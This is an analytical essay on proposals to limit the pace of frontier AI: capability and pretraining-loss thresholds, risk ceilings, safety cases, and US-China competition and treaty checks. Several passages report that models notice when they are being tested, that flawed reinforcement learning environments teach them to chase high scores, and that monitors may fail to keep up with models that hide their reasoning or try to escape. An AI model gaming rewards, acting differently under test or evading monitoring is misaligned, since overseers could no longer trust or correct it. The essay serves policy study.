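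Either way, the agency would have to judge a model that does not exist yet. Labs can use small training runs to forecast how accurately a bigger model will predict text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits in a post OpenAI published on 22 November that labs cannot forecast which new abilities will come with that accuracy. An agency would therefore need to test a model several times during training and be able to stop the run partway through.

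Lawmakers also have to decide which labs the rules cover. California's and New York's rules apply to labs with models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that laws on frontier AI largely assumed that bigger pretraining runs would produce more capable models, just as labs were turning to other methods. The threshold already looks too high. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. Anthropic has argued since June for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, but better algorithms could eventually let labs train a frontier model with fewer operations than that too. A rule based on measured capability would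 not have this weakness.

Mowshowitz supports mandatory testing but points out that the major labs already test their models before release. A mandate would add consequences for models that fail, and he wants Anthropic to explain how those consequences would be enforced.

### OpenAI's proposal

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out their own plan in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first requirement would concern whether people can still monitor models, because this has become harder as models have improved.

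So far this resembles Amodei's plan, but Altman and Brockman also want to limit how much smarter than people AI may become. They would apply the limit even to a perfectly aligned system, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. Amodei's principle would let a lab continue once its safeguards had caught up, while OpenAI's could make the lab wait until people had become more capable or more confident in their methods of control.

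Altman and Brockman concede that applying the standards will take judgement, but they do not say who would set the thresholds, assess the evidence or punish a lab that ignores the result. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the limit on superintelligence a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot". He has also suggested that labs could discuss OpenAI's preferred measure as part of their work under the voluntary White House Accord.

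Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, and that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A shared standard without an enforcer would leave OpenAI in the same position, because nobody would check whether other labs followed it.

### What pretraining loss measures

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity comes from pretraining loss. To measure the loss, a lab takes text that the model did not see in training and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the lab checks how much probability it gave to the right one. The loss is

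L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where N is the number of tokens in the text and p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A model that was certain and right every time would have a loss of 0.

Perplexity is e^L, so researchers also call the loss, L, log-perplexity. At a loss of 0.91, perplexity is about 2.5, which means the model's uncertainty is on average the same as in a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens. At a loss of 0.70, perplexity is about 2.

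Pachocki's post gives the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own codebase. The table's more exact values for the last two models come from 机器之心.

| Model or range | Loss | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Models of 2026 | Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
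| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | At about 0.76, groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | None given |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | New transformative abilities that he cannot name |

He proposes that the labs agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. If the first limit were 0.70, OpenAI's unreleased model would already be nearly halfway from GPT-6.2 Astra to that limit.

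Loss has advantages as the measure to limit. Labs have tracked it for years, whereas most benchmarks quickly become too easy for models. Labs can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki mainly worries that AI could produce an avalanche of discoveries about pretraining as early as 2027, and a limit on loss would apply whether people or AI had made them.

Loss tracks ability only loosely, however. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though GPT-5.2 could do far more. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss has been falling roughly four to ten times as fast as before, according to a METR analysis that 机器之心 cites, but the rise in Epoch index scores has not sped up as much. Loss also doesn't measure how smart a model is compared with people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. Buck Shlegeris and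 colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next token better than people did.

### Why raw figures mislead

Labs split text into tokens in different ways, and this alone can change the loss. Suppose that two models predict the same text equally well, and that adding up −ln p over the whole text gives 1,200 for both. The first lab's software splits the text into 1,300 tokens, and the second lab's splits it into 1,700:

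- first lab: 1,200 / 1,300 = 0.92
- second lab: 1,200 / 1,700 = 0.71

On OpenAI's scale, the first model would look like GPT-4, and the second would seem just short of the range where Pachocki expects new abilities.

Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive common limit would stop Anthropic first, as Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out. OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment was not hard. One remedy is to divide by the length of the text in bytes, which does not depend on how anyone splits it:

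bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

If the text in the example is 6,000 bytes long, both models score 0.29.

The problem may also distort OpenAI's own curve. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company switched to software that generally produces longer tokens, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that Pachocki may not have corrected for this. If he didn't, the curve understates progress in those years.

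Labs would also have to use the same test text. Microsoft has shown that this can work. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's text and reported a loss of 0.819. The two companies already split text the same way. A common rule would need a text that no lab owns or has trained on.

### Anthropic publishes its own curve

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the company's equivalent figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, as listed by 机器之心. The loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, then to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026 scored 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225.

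These numbers look far lower than OpenAI's, but each lab used its own data and units. Kaplan says readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Both curves drop much more steeply in 2026.

Outsiders miss a lot of progress because they don't see unreleased models. By August, Anthropic had a model that almost matched Fable 5.2 on loss. Its November model scored 186.3 on the company's in-house version of the Epoch index, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. If that version uses the same scale as Epoch's, the gap equals about half a year of progress at the rate Epoch AI measured.

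Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, as four OpenAI models show:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which scores 12 points higher.

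Labs could also make their loss look worse than it is. Kaplan says a lab could change the last phase of pretraining, or train partly towards some other goal, without harming the finished model. The lab would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers don't pay for a low loss. To score badly on an index of finished models, however, a lab would have to sell a worse product or lie.

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push labs towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flaw in one can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of doing what people want. Such flaws contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also compares four Claude models that had the same training after pretraining. On an automated test of misaligned behaviour,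 where lower is better, the smallest scored 3.19 and the largest 2.67.

That comparison is weak evidence, as Kaplan admits. It covers four models from one company, and the largest was also the best at noticing that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well because of the test. OpenAI worries about the opposite danger, that stronger pretraining lets a model do more of its reasoning where nobody can read it. Kaplan concedes that Claude Mythos 5.1 controls its written reasoning on request better than earlier models did. He expects the AI systems that monitor other models to improve along with them, but nobody has shown that the monitors will keep up.

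Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add scores for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain. Embedded evaluators would test unreleased models, and a waiting period would give them time.

The two companies' positions are closer than this exchange suggests. Pachocki had already listed progress outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his measure, and he asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". The more serious problem is that both positions lack specifics. OpenAI employees said that Pachocki was not making a specific proposal, and press accounts of Kaplan's reply give no number at which Anthropic would stop.

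### What labs could still do under a loss limit

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows how easily a lab could cheat. A capable model that never outputs the letter Z would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and its loss would be infinite because −ln 0 is infinite. Auditors would catch this at once, but they might miss a milder version. If a lab made its model do worse on one token in 200, with 20 added to the loss on each of those tokens, the average loss would rise by 0.1. A model with a true loss of 0.73 would then score 0.83 and look weaker than Microsoft's.

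Auditors could read the training code and data, or briefly retrain the model to see whether hidden ability returned. Some cases would still be hard to judge, because a lab may have honest reasons to change how it splits text into tokens or to train a model to predict several tokens at once.

Larsen and colleagues also worry that researchers could stockpile better pretraining methods under the limit. This would allow the same kind of catch-up as chips installed during a stop, and anyone who stole the methods could use them in the meantime. Reinforcement learning would also continue. Larsen and colleagues think current pretrained models may already be good enough for labs to reach a superhuman AI researcher without more pretraining, and such a system could probably then build smarter AI despite the limit.

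They still favour a loss limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because even a limit with gaps would slow development and the labs could amend it. This seems right as long as the limit doesn't replace a stronger measure. Davidmanheim would first stop all training until the labs agreed on rules. In a comment on his post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that nobody yet knows how to gather strong evidence that it would be safe to resume. The same problem affects any limit that is lifted when a lab proves its model safe.

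### A ceiling on risk

A regulator could also limit risk directly. In the AI Futures Project's example, no company may run more than a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in any month, and outside assessors estimate that chance.

The assessors would work from a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer states a main claim, for example that the model cannot escape the company's computers. It then breaks that claim into smaller ones, such as that the model lacks the hacking skills to escape or that monitors would catch an attempt, and supports each with evidence. The assessors look for gaps and estimate the remaining risk. Altman endorsed the basic idea in September, when he told the UN Security Council that developers should not train an AI system unless they could make a strong case that it would remain under human control,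 according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

A ceiling of 1% a month on the risk of catastrophe allows a yearly risk of about 11%, since the chance of getting through twelve months without one is 0.99¹², or 0.886. If three companies are each at the ceiling and their risks are independent, the yearly risk is about 30%. A ceiling for each company therefore permits more overall risk as more companies develop frontier AI, unless the regulator divides a single limit among them.

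Other industries have used safety cases for decades, with mixed results. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. But in 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire and crashed over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. The official review found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had treated the work largely as paperwork.

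### Can a regulator also promise a deadline?

If safety research goes badly, a lab under a risk ceiling may have to wait a long time, and a foreign rival could overtake it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examines when a regulator can promise both a risk ceiling close to 1% a month and a delay of no more than a year. His scenario again uses the AI Futures Project's figures for development at full speed, which are 18 months and a 75% risk.

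- Without safety research, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Researchers must therefore halve the danger 5.8 times, because log₂ 57 is about 5.8.
- If the lab puts all its compute into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the whole task takes 17.2 months.
- The lab has at most 30 months, made up of the 18 months of development at full speed and the 12 months of permitted delay.
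- 17.2 divided by 30 is 0.57. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can keep both promises.

This is a minimum, since the lab must also spend some compute on building the model. In Gan's solution, the lab first puts all its compute into safety research, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. Compute quadruples in a year, so after a year's wait the lab can follow that path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and spend the other seven eighths on safety research.

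This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least about 69% as productive as Gan assumes, which is 21% above the minimum. At that level, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, and they get nothing for the first two. A company with Anthropic's compute bills could hardly survive those two years without public money. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the version of the plan that loses the least value needs only 7.5 months of learning first, and customers lose 4.1% of the five-year value.

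Gan's result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. He also assumes that lessons from today's models will keep protecting people from much stronger ones. If those lessons go out of date, research must be more productive for his plan to work. He models only one lab and represents its rival only as a deadline.

The comparison with compute limits is more reliable than the percentages. A rule that fixes how a lab divides its compute causes a predictable delay but leaves the level of danger unknown. With a risk ceiling, the danger is predictable but the delay is not, and development could halt for a very long time if safety research makes less progress than hoped. People who fear a catastrophe more than another country taking the lead may see such a halt as the purpose of a ceiling.

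### How good are the measurements?

Thresholds and ceilings both rely on tests, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reasoned about what a test was meant to measure respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. So recognising a test does not always make a model behave better in it. Models that scored better in testing also tended to behave better in real use.

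Tests can therefore still help a regulator rank models. But to apply a ceiling, an assessor also has to estimate whether the risk is 0.5% or 5%. Pretraining loss may suffer less from this problem, since a lab can measure it before reinforcement learning has taught the model to pursue scores, but it is a less direct measure of the danger.

Estimates of the danger run from the 5 to 10% that researchers typically give in surveys to the 75% in the AI Futures Project's example. These are estimates for somewhat different questions, but the gap is too large to be explained by wording alone. Nuclear regulators also work with estimated probabilities, but they have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable records for AI that escapes human control.

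A regulator could ask several independent assessors for estimates and publish the range. It could also decide in advance whether a developer may proceed when the evidence is inconclusive. Under a rule that required a convincing safety case, OpenAI would have had to hold Astra back when its outside testers could not tell whether it was safe.

Written thresholds also need someone to judge whether they have been crossed. Mowshowitz recounts that METR's Ajeya Cotra, after reading METR's report on Anthropic, concluded that the company appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own scaling policy. Her conclusion remains an opinion unless someone outside the company has the authority to make that finding.

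### Would the big labs write the rules?

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies steer a regulator to serve their own interests. He said Anthropic was driving a wave of state rules that hurt start-ups. If an agency could block training, established labs would have much more to gain from influencing it.

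However, a capability limit would restrain the leaders first. If the labs set a limit of 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, Microsoft could keep improving its model from 0.819 while OpenAI waited near the limit. Leaders who propose such a limit would be letting rivals catch up, so it would be a poor way to protect a monopoly. A small start-up that trains nothing near the limit would not have to stop.

Sacks's objection is stronger when applied to the details. Newcomers may struggle to pay for compliance, and the choice of test could favor one lab. OpenAI's loss figures come from its own private code, and Microsoft needed OpenAI's permission to use that code. If it became the official test, OpenAI could train on similar code and would know better than anyone how to score well or badly. The best protection is for an independent body to choose the test and for the public, not the labs, to pay the assessors.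 Even then, many qualified assessors will have worked for a lab or hope to.

### Could the regulator abuse its power?

An agency that can block a training run can also favour the president's allies. It might delay a company that had criticised the administration, or exempt models built for the armed forces. Altman voiced a related fear in August, when he complained about people who would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", according to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*. Three months later he called for limits, but through shared standards rather than a named agency.

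Congress could reduce the danger by making the agency decide within a fixed time and publish its reasons, and by letting companies appeal to a court. It could also appoint commissioners for staggered terms, though presidents have increasingly claimed the right to dismiss such officials.

The type of limit matters more. A loss limit leaves an official little discretion, since two auditors who run the same model on the same text should get the same number. But loss is the easiest measure for labs to distort, and it is a poor measure of danger. A risk ceiling limits the danger directly but gives the official the most room for abuse. One compromise is to use loss and capability scores only to trigger a short, automatic halt, during which independent assessors review the safety case. The agency would need their written findings to extend the halt. A judge could check in a day whether a model had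 crossed the threshold for a halt, but would struggle to decide whether a risk estimate of 1.2% should have been 0.8%.

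## Would a limit in one country survive competition from others?

A law that bound every American lab would end the race among those labs but not their race with China. If they slowed down and Chinese labs did not, Chinese labs might take the lead within a year or two. Dangerous AI would then arrive almost as soon as it would have without the law, leaving safety researchers little extra time, and it would come from developers whom American voters and courts cannot reach. American labs might also lack the models they need to defend against Chinese ones. In TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly argues that American labs must keep their advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI.

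The objection assumes that Chinese labs would continue at full speed and that they could do so without American progress to learn from. The first assumption may be wrong. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) warns that the idea of a race oversimplifies what the two countries want, since Chinese policymakers put a lot of effort into lowering costs and becoming self-sufficient in chips. But few governments would stake their security on Chinese labs slowing down. The second assumption is easier to test.

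### How far behind are Chinese labs?

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, examined the objection in December 2026. Its analysis starts from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The gap has varied between 4 and 14 months since 2023. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American labs often use their best models internally for months first, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. The newsletter's author therefore thinks the true American lead is about two months longer.

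How far Chinese labs are behind depends on the date you count from. In June, Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese lab Z.ai, said that China would have a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. If a Chinese lab did this in December, the gap would be six months counting from Mythos's general release in June, but ten months counting from February, when Anthropic already had the model.

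Chinese labs would be further behind if they could not follow American ones. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese labs, even counting the chips Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, that advantage alone should put American labs about 13 months ahead. IFP thinks Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months by training on the outputs of American models. ChinaTalk therefore estimates that the gap is 6 to 7 months today and would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese labs had no American work to follow.

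The 6.5-month figure is the weakest here because IFP had little evidence beyond cases such as DeepSeek's published experiments with its R1 model. ChinaTalk is also not convinced that Chinese labs have cleverer algorithms that make up for scarce chips, as some people claim, since labs with more chips can run more experiments and American labs can copy Chinese innovations too.

### How American work reaches Chinese labs

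ChinaTalk compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who keeps up with much less effort by riding close behind the leader, out of the wind. The best-known way for a lab to follow like this is distillation, in which it trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. In February, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese companies had held about 16 million exchanges with Claude to do this. In September, it reported a campaign by Alibaba with 151 million exchanges. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that distillation is widely accepted in the industry and that American labs have recast it as theft.

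Chinese labs also benefit in less controversial ways. They read published research and avoid methods that American labs have found useless. They can buy training data and reinforcement learning environments months after American labs, when sellers charge much less. Chinese companies also get American chips from smugglers and foreign cloud providers. Spies may steal secrets or a model's weights.

American labs are trying to stop distillation. They hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be harvesting answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers already offer Chinese customers access to Claude through foreign proxies. Coding is especially hard to protect, because a model that edits files on a customer's computer has to show the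 customer what it is doing. A Chinese lab can train on those actions without seeing the reasoning behind them.

### What limits and delays would do to the gap

A cap on research compute would reduce American labs' lead, but by less than the size of the cap suggests, because capability rises much more slowly than compute. On IFP's figures, 16 times the compute (four doublings) corresponds to 13 months, or about 3.25 months per doubling.

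The table applies this rule to the compute limits proposed for American labs, assuming that Chinese labs keep spending half their compute on capability research and that copying always cuts the American lead in half.

| American compute spent on capability research | American research compute compared with Chinese | Lead without copying | Lead with copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no limit) | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
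| 15% | 4.8 times | 7.4 months | 3.7 months |
| 5% | 1.6 times | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

The figures for the two limits were not published by IFP or ChinaTalk, and they are only as reliable as the rule used to calculate them. They are consistent with ChinaTalk's conclusion that American labs would probably keep a lead. A lab can't overtake the leader by copying, because once it has caught up it has nothing left to copy. To overtake American labs, Chinese labs would have to do more research of their own than American labs do. Under a 5% limit that would no longer be difficult, because a 60% increase in Chinese compute would be enough.

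If American labs delayed the release of each new model by an extra six months, Chinese labs would have to learn from models six months older. According to ChinaTalk, this would preserve the true gap between the two countries' labs and might even widen it. But like any limit on release alone, the delay would not slow the pace of development, and the public would know even less about the newest models.

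Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks what would happen if the leading country stopped altogether. In the simplest version of his model, the follower closes the gap at a monthly speed of

a + δG

where G is the gap in capability, a is the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by copying. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks and there is less and less to copy. The follower catches up after

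T* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months

In Gan's main scenario, where the follower's research also accelerates, copying supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. The follower begins six months behind and takes twelve months to catch up. Gan took both of those figures from the AI Futures Project and calculated the 81% from them, so the result is not independent support for ChinaTalk.

More surprisingly, he finds that some domestic limits could make the world less safe. If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80% in his scenario. A limit of 5% on the leader's capability research, with 25% of its compute reserved for safety, lowers this to 41%. A ceiling on the leader's risk raises it to 97%, and a rule that AI research must use older models raises it to 87%. These two rules slow the leader most when its models are nearly at their most capable, which gives a less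 careful follower time to catch up. Slowing most at that stage looked like an advantage when there was no foreign rival. The percentages depend on Gan's assumption that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country completes the journey, but a government that expects a rival to keep racing has reason to spread a slowdown more evenly.

### Models that anyone can download

Chinese labs publish many of their strongest models as open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, put the gap at four to eight months. ChinaTalk's estimate of six to seven months for Chinese labs falls within the British range. Epoch's shorter estimate also counted American open models such as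 Meta's. The Epoch and British estimates are a year old. In July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 frightened many Americans in the field who had thought they were pulling further ahead, according to ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*.

Open weights limit what any government can achieve. A regulator can order a lab to withdraw a model from sale, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. If open models trail the American frontier by about six months, a dangerous ability that appears in an American model could be available to anyone with enough chips half a year later. Slowing the American frontier would delay this too, to the extent that open models depend on American work.

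Beijing may itself restrict such releases. Trivium China, a research firm, discussed reports in July that China's commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls that could change how they publish weights. In the United States, 25 companies, including Nvidia and OpenAI, signed an open letter that month against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models.

### Do export controls lengthen the lead?

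The United States can also try to hold Chinese labs back by denying them chips. Its November 2026 rules restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites an IFP forecast that by the end of 2027, rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute, and smuggling another 7%. If the rules stopped both completely, China would lose about 40% of its advanced compute. At 3.25 months per doubling, this would add a little over two months to the American lead, before accounting for any copying.

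That is an upper estimate, since the effect depends on how strictly Washington enforces the rules. The effect of earlier controls is also hard to judge, because nobody can observe how Chinese labs would have done without them. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Chinese buyers have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can get under licence. Bessent told CNBC that the Chinese were trying to build an alternative and were probably many years behind. Export controls have probably lengthened the lead so far, but they may do less once Chinese factories catch up.

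A participant in a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations argues that chips are a better target than distillation, which the United States probably can't stop completely. In Gan's model, halving the rate of copying gives a halted leader 2.9 more months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity gives only 1.3. But Gan leaves out how difficult each would be, which is the participant's reason for preferring chips.

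### Is the American lead long enough?

Amodei and the AI Futures Project mainly disagree about how much time safety research needs. Lifland reads Amodei's November essay as implying that a slowdown in the United States could make the risks very small, though Amodei does not quite say so. Lifland and his colleagues think learning to build superintelligence safely will take many years of slowdown. No estimate of the US lead over China is nearly that long, so they conclude that the United States probably needs an agreement.

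Amodei has said that an extra year or two of research on today's models could greatly reduce the risk. In Gan's scenario, a leader that stops completely has twelve months before its rival catches up, so if one year is enough, the United States could just about gain it alone. Two years would be much riskier. American labs could slow down instead of stopping, which would leave Chinese labs with less to copy but would also gain less time for safety. Amodei's plan therefore depends more on its third step, an agreement with authoritarian governments, than his emphasis on domestic law suggests.

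The AI Futures Project's plan needs a Chinese government willing to negotiate and an American government willing to pause first to show it is serious. But the group does not think domestic limits have to wait for a treaty. In August, Lifland and colleagues argued that it might be good to start with American limits, which would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and less to steal, and then extend those limits to other countries.

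### How could inspectors check an agreement?

Under Plan A, a treaty proposed by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would agree in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country would declare its compute. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and labs could train models only in audited data centres.

In November 2025, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a stricter draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training took, and monitor those above 10²². People could keep using existing models. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia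 H100 chips would have to move it to a monitored site.

A rough calculation shows why the limit on clusters is so low. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 16 of them would need

10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

to reach the banned level, which is about five years. A thousand hidden chips could do it in a month.

Inspectors could use several kinds of evidence:

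- **Chip counts.** Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could compare production and sales records with the chips they find. Chips that smugglers have already moved would be harder to trace.
- **Power use.** A site with 100,000 H100s draws roughly 140 megawatts, including cooling. Such a site could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month, and its power lines and cooling equipment would be visible from space. Sixteen chips use no more power than a small business.
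- **Data-centre inspection.** Electricity use doesn't show whether chips are training a model or serving customers. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips save occasional snapshots of a model's weights. Inspectors could then repeat short stretches of the declared training and see whether the results match.

These measures would not detect a researcher who devises a better algorithm. Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, had already found that many new algorithms need too few chips to be monitored under it. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence, but that ban is much harder to verify than a limit on data centres. Scher and colleagues concede that new methods could undermine the agreement and that the political will for it does not yet exist. Governments may also fear what inspectors would learn. Gan cites research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who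 argue that arms control is rare because the openness it requires can threaten a country's security.

### Why a pause gets harder to keep

A country that discovers cheating also needs enough time to respond. In Gan's scenario, both countries stop capability research but keep installing chips. The gap in capability stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more chips and catches up sooner. It needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating at once, 8.6 if it starts after a year, and 5.7 if it starts after two years.

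He then calculates how much time is enough. In his example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both sides comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the other side finds out too late, and 1.0 if both race. If q is the chance that inspectors catch a cheat in time, compliance pays when

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × (1 − q) + 1.0 × q

so q must be at least 0.7/2.2, or 32%. Suppose inspectors detect a secret programme at an average rate of m per month. The chance that they do so within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so a shorter window requires more intensive monitoring. But neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race. In the example this pays for a rate of at most 0.056 a month, and the countries then need a window of at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months.

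| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries commit to the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It cannot start |

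Plan A's pause would have to last 60 months. That comparison is less damning than it looks, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration and treats a temporary lead as decisive. In his scenario, a follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first after it restarts. On the other hand, with a 32% chance of detection, 68% of attempts to cheat would go undetected, which would do little to reassure a government that fears extinction.

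In Gan's model, catch-up time falls during a pause only because compute keeps growing. An agreement that also stopped both countries from adding chips would prevent that fall, and inspectors who were already counting chips could check compliance. It would also require a much bigger sacrifice from both countries' chip and AI industries.

### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

The US and Chinese governments have started talking about AI, but not about its pace. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the first dialogue in September, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It was part of the two countries' regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The channel was not yet working by mid-November, and officials still relied on direct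 contact, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

The presidents agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Bessent in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. Officials scheduled the next AI dialogue for 27 November. Before the summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange ways of testing advanced models and discuss how to warn each other about safety problems.

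None of these plans would slow either country down. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Shared tests and a working hotline would still be useful first steps, because a treaty limiting the pace of AI development would need common ways to measure models and report violations. The chip dispute makes progress harder. China's commerce ministry said the November export rules violated understandings between the two presidents, although it then extended the suspension of its own curbs on minerals such as gallium.

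### Britain's call for a global pact

On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement he wants to name the Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should check how developers manage those risks; and the public should be confident that AI does good. The list does not include a speed limit, though the independent checks could provide evidence for one.

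Britain will chair the G20 group of the largest economies in 2027 and hopes its members will sign the compact at their summit that November. Burnham said that waiting until then would be too slow, according to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). At the rate METR measured in January, the length of the tasks AI can complete would double almost three times before the summit. Meanwhile, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has put international agreement ahead of an AI law of its own.

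Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China, which are G20 members. Xi has said that AI should remain under human control. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, a remark that Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts with Burnham's appeal. If the United States refused to sign, the compact would cover few frontier labs, since even Google DeepMind, headquartered in London, belongs to an American company.
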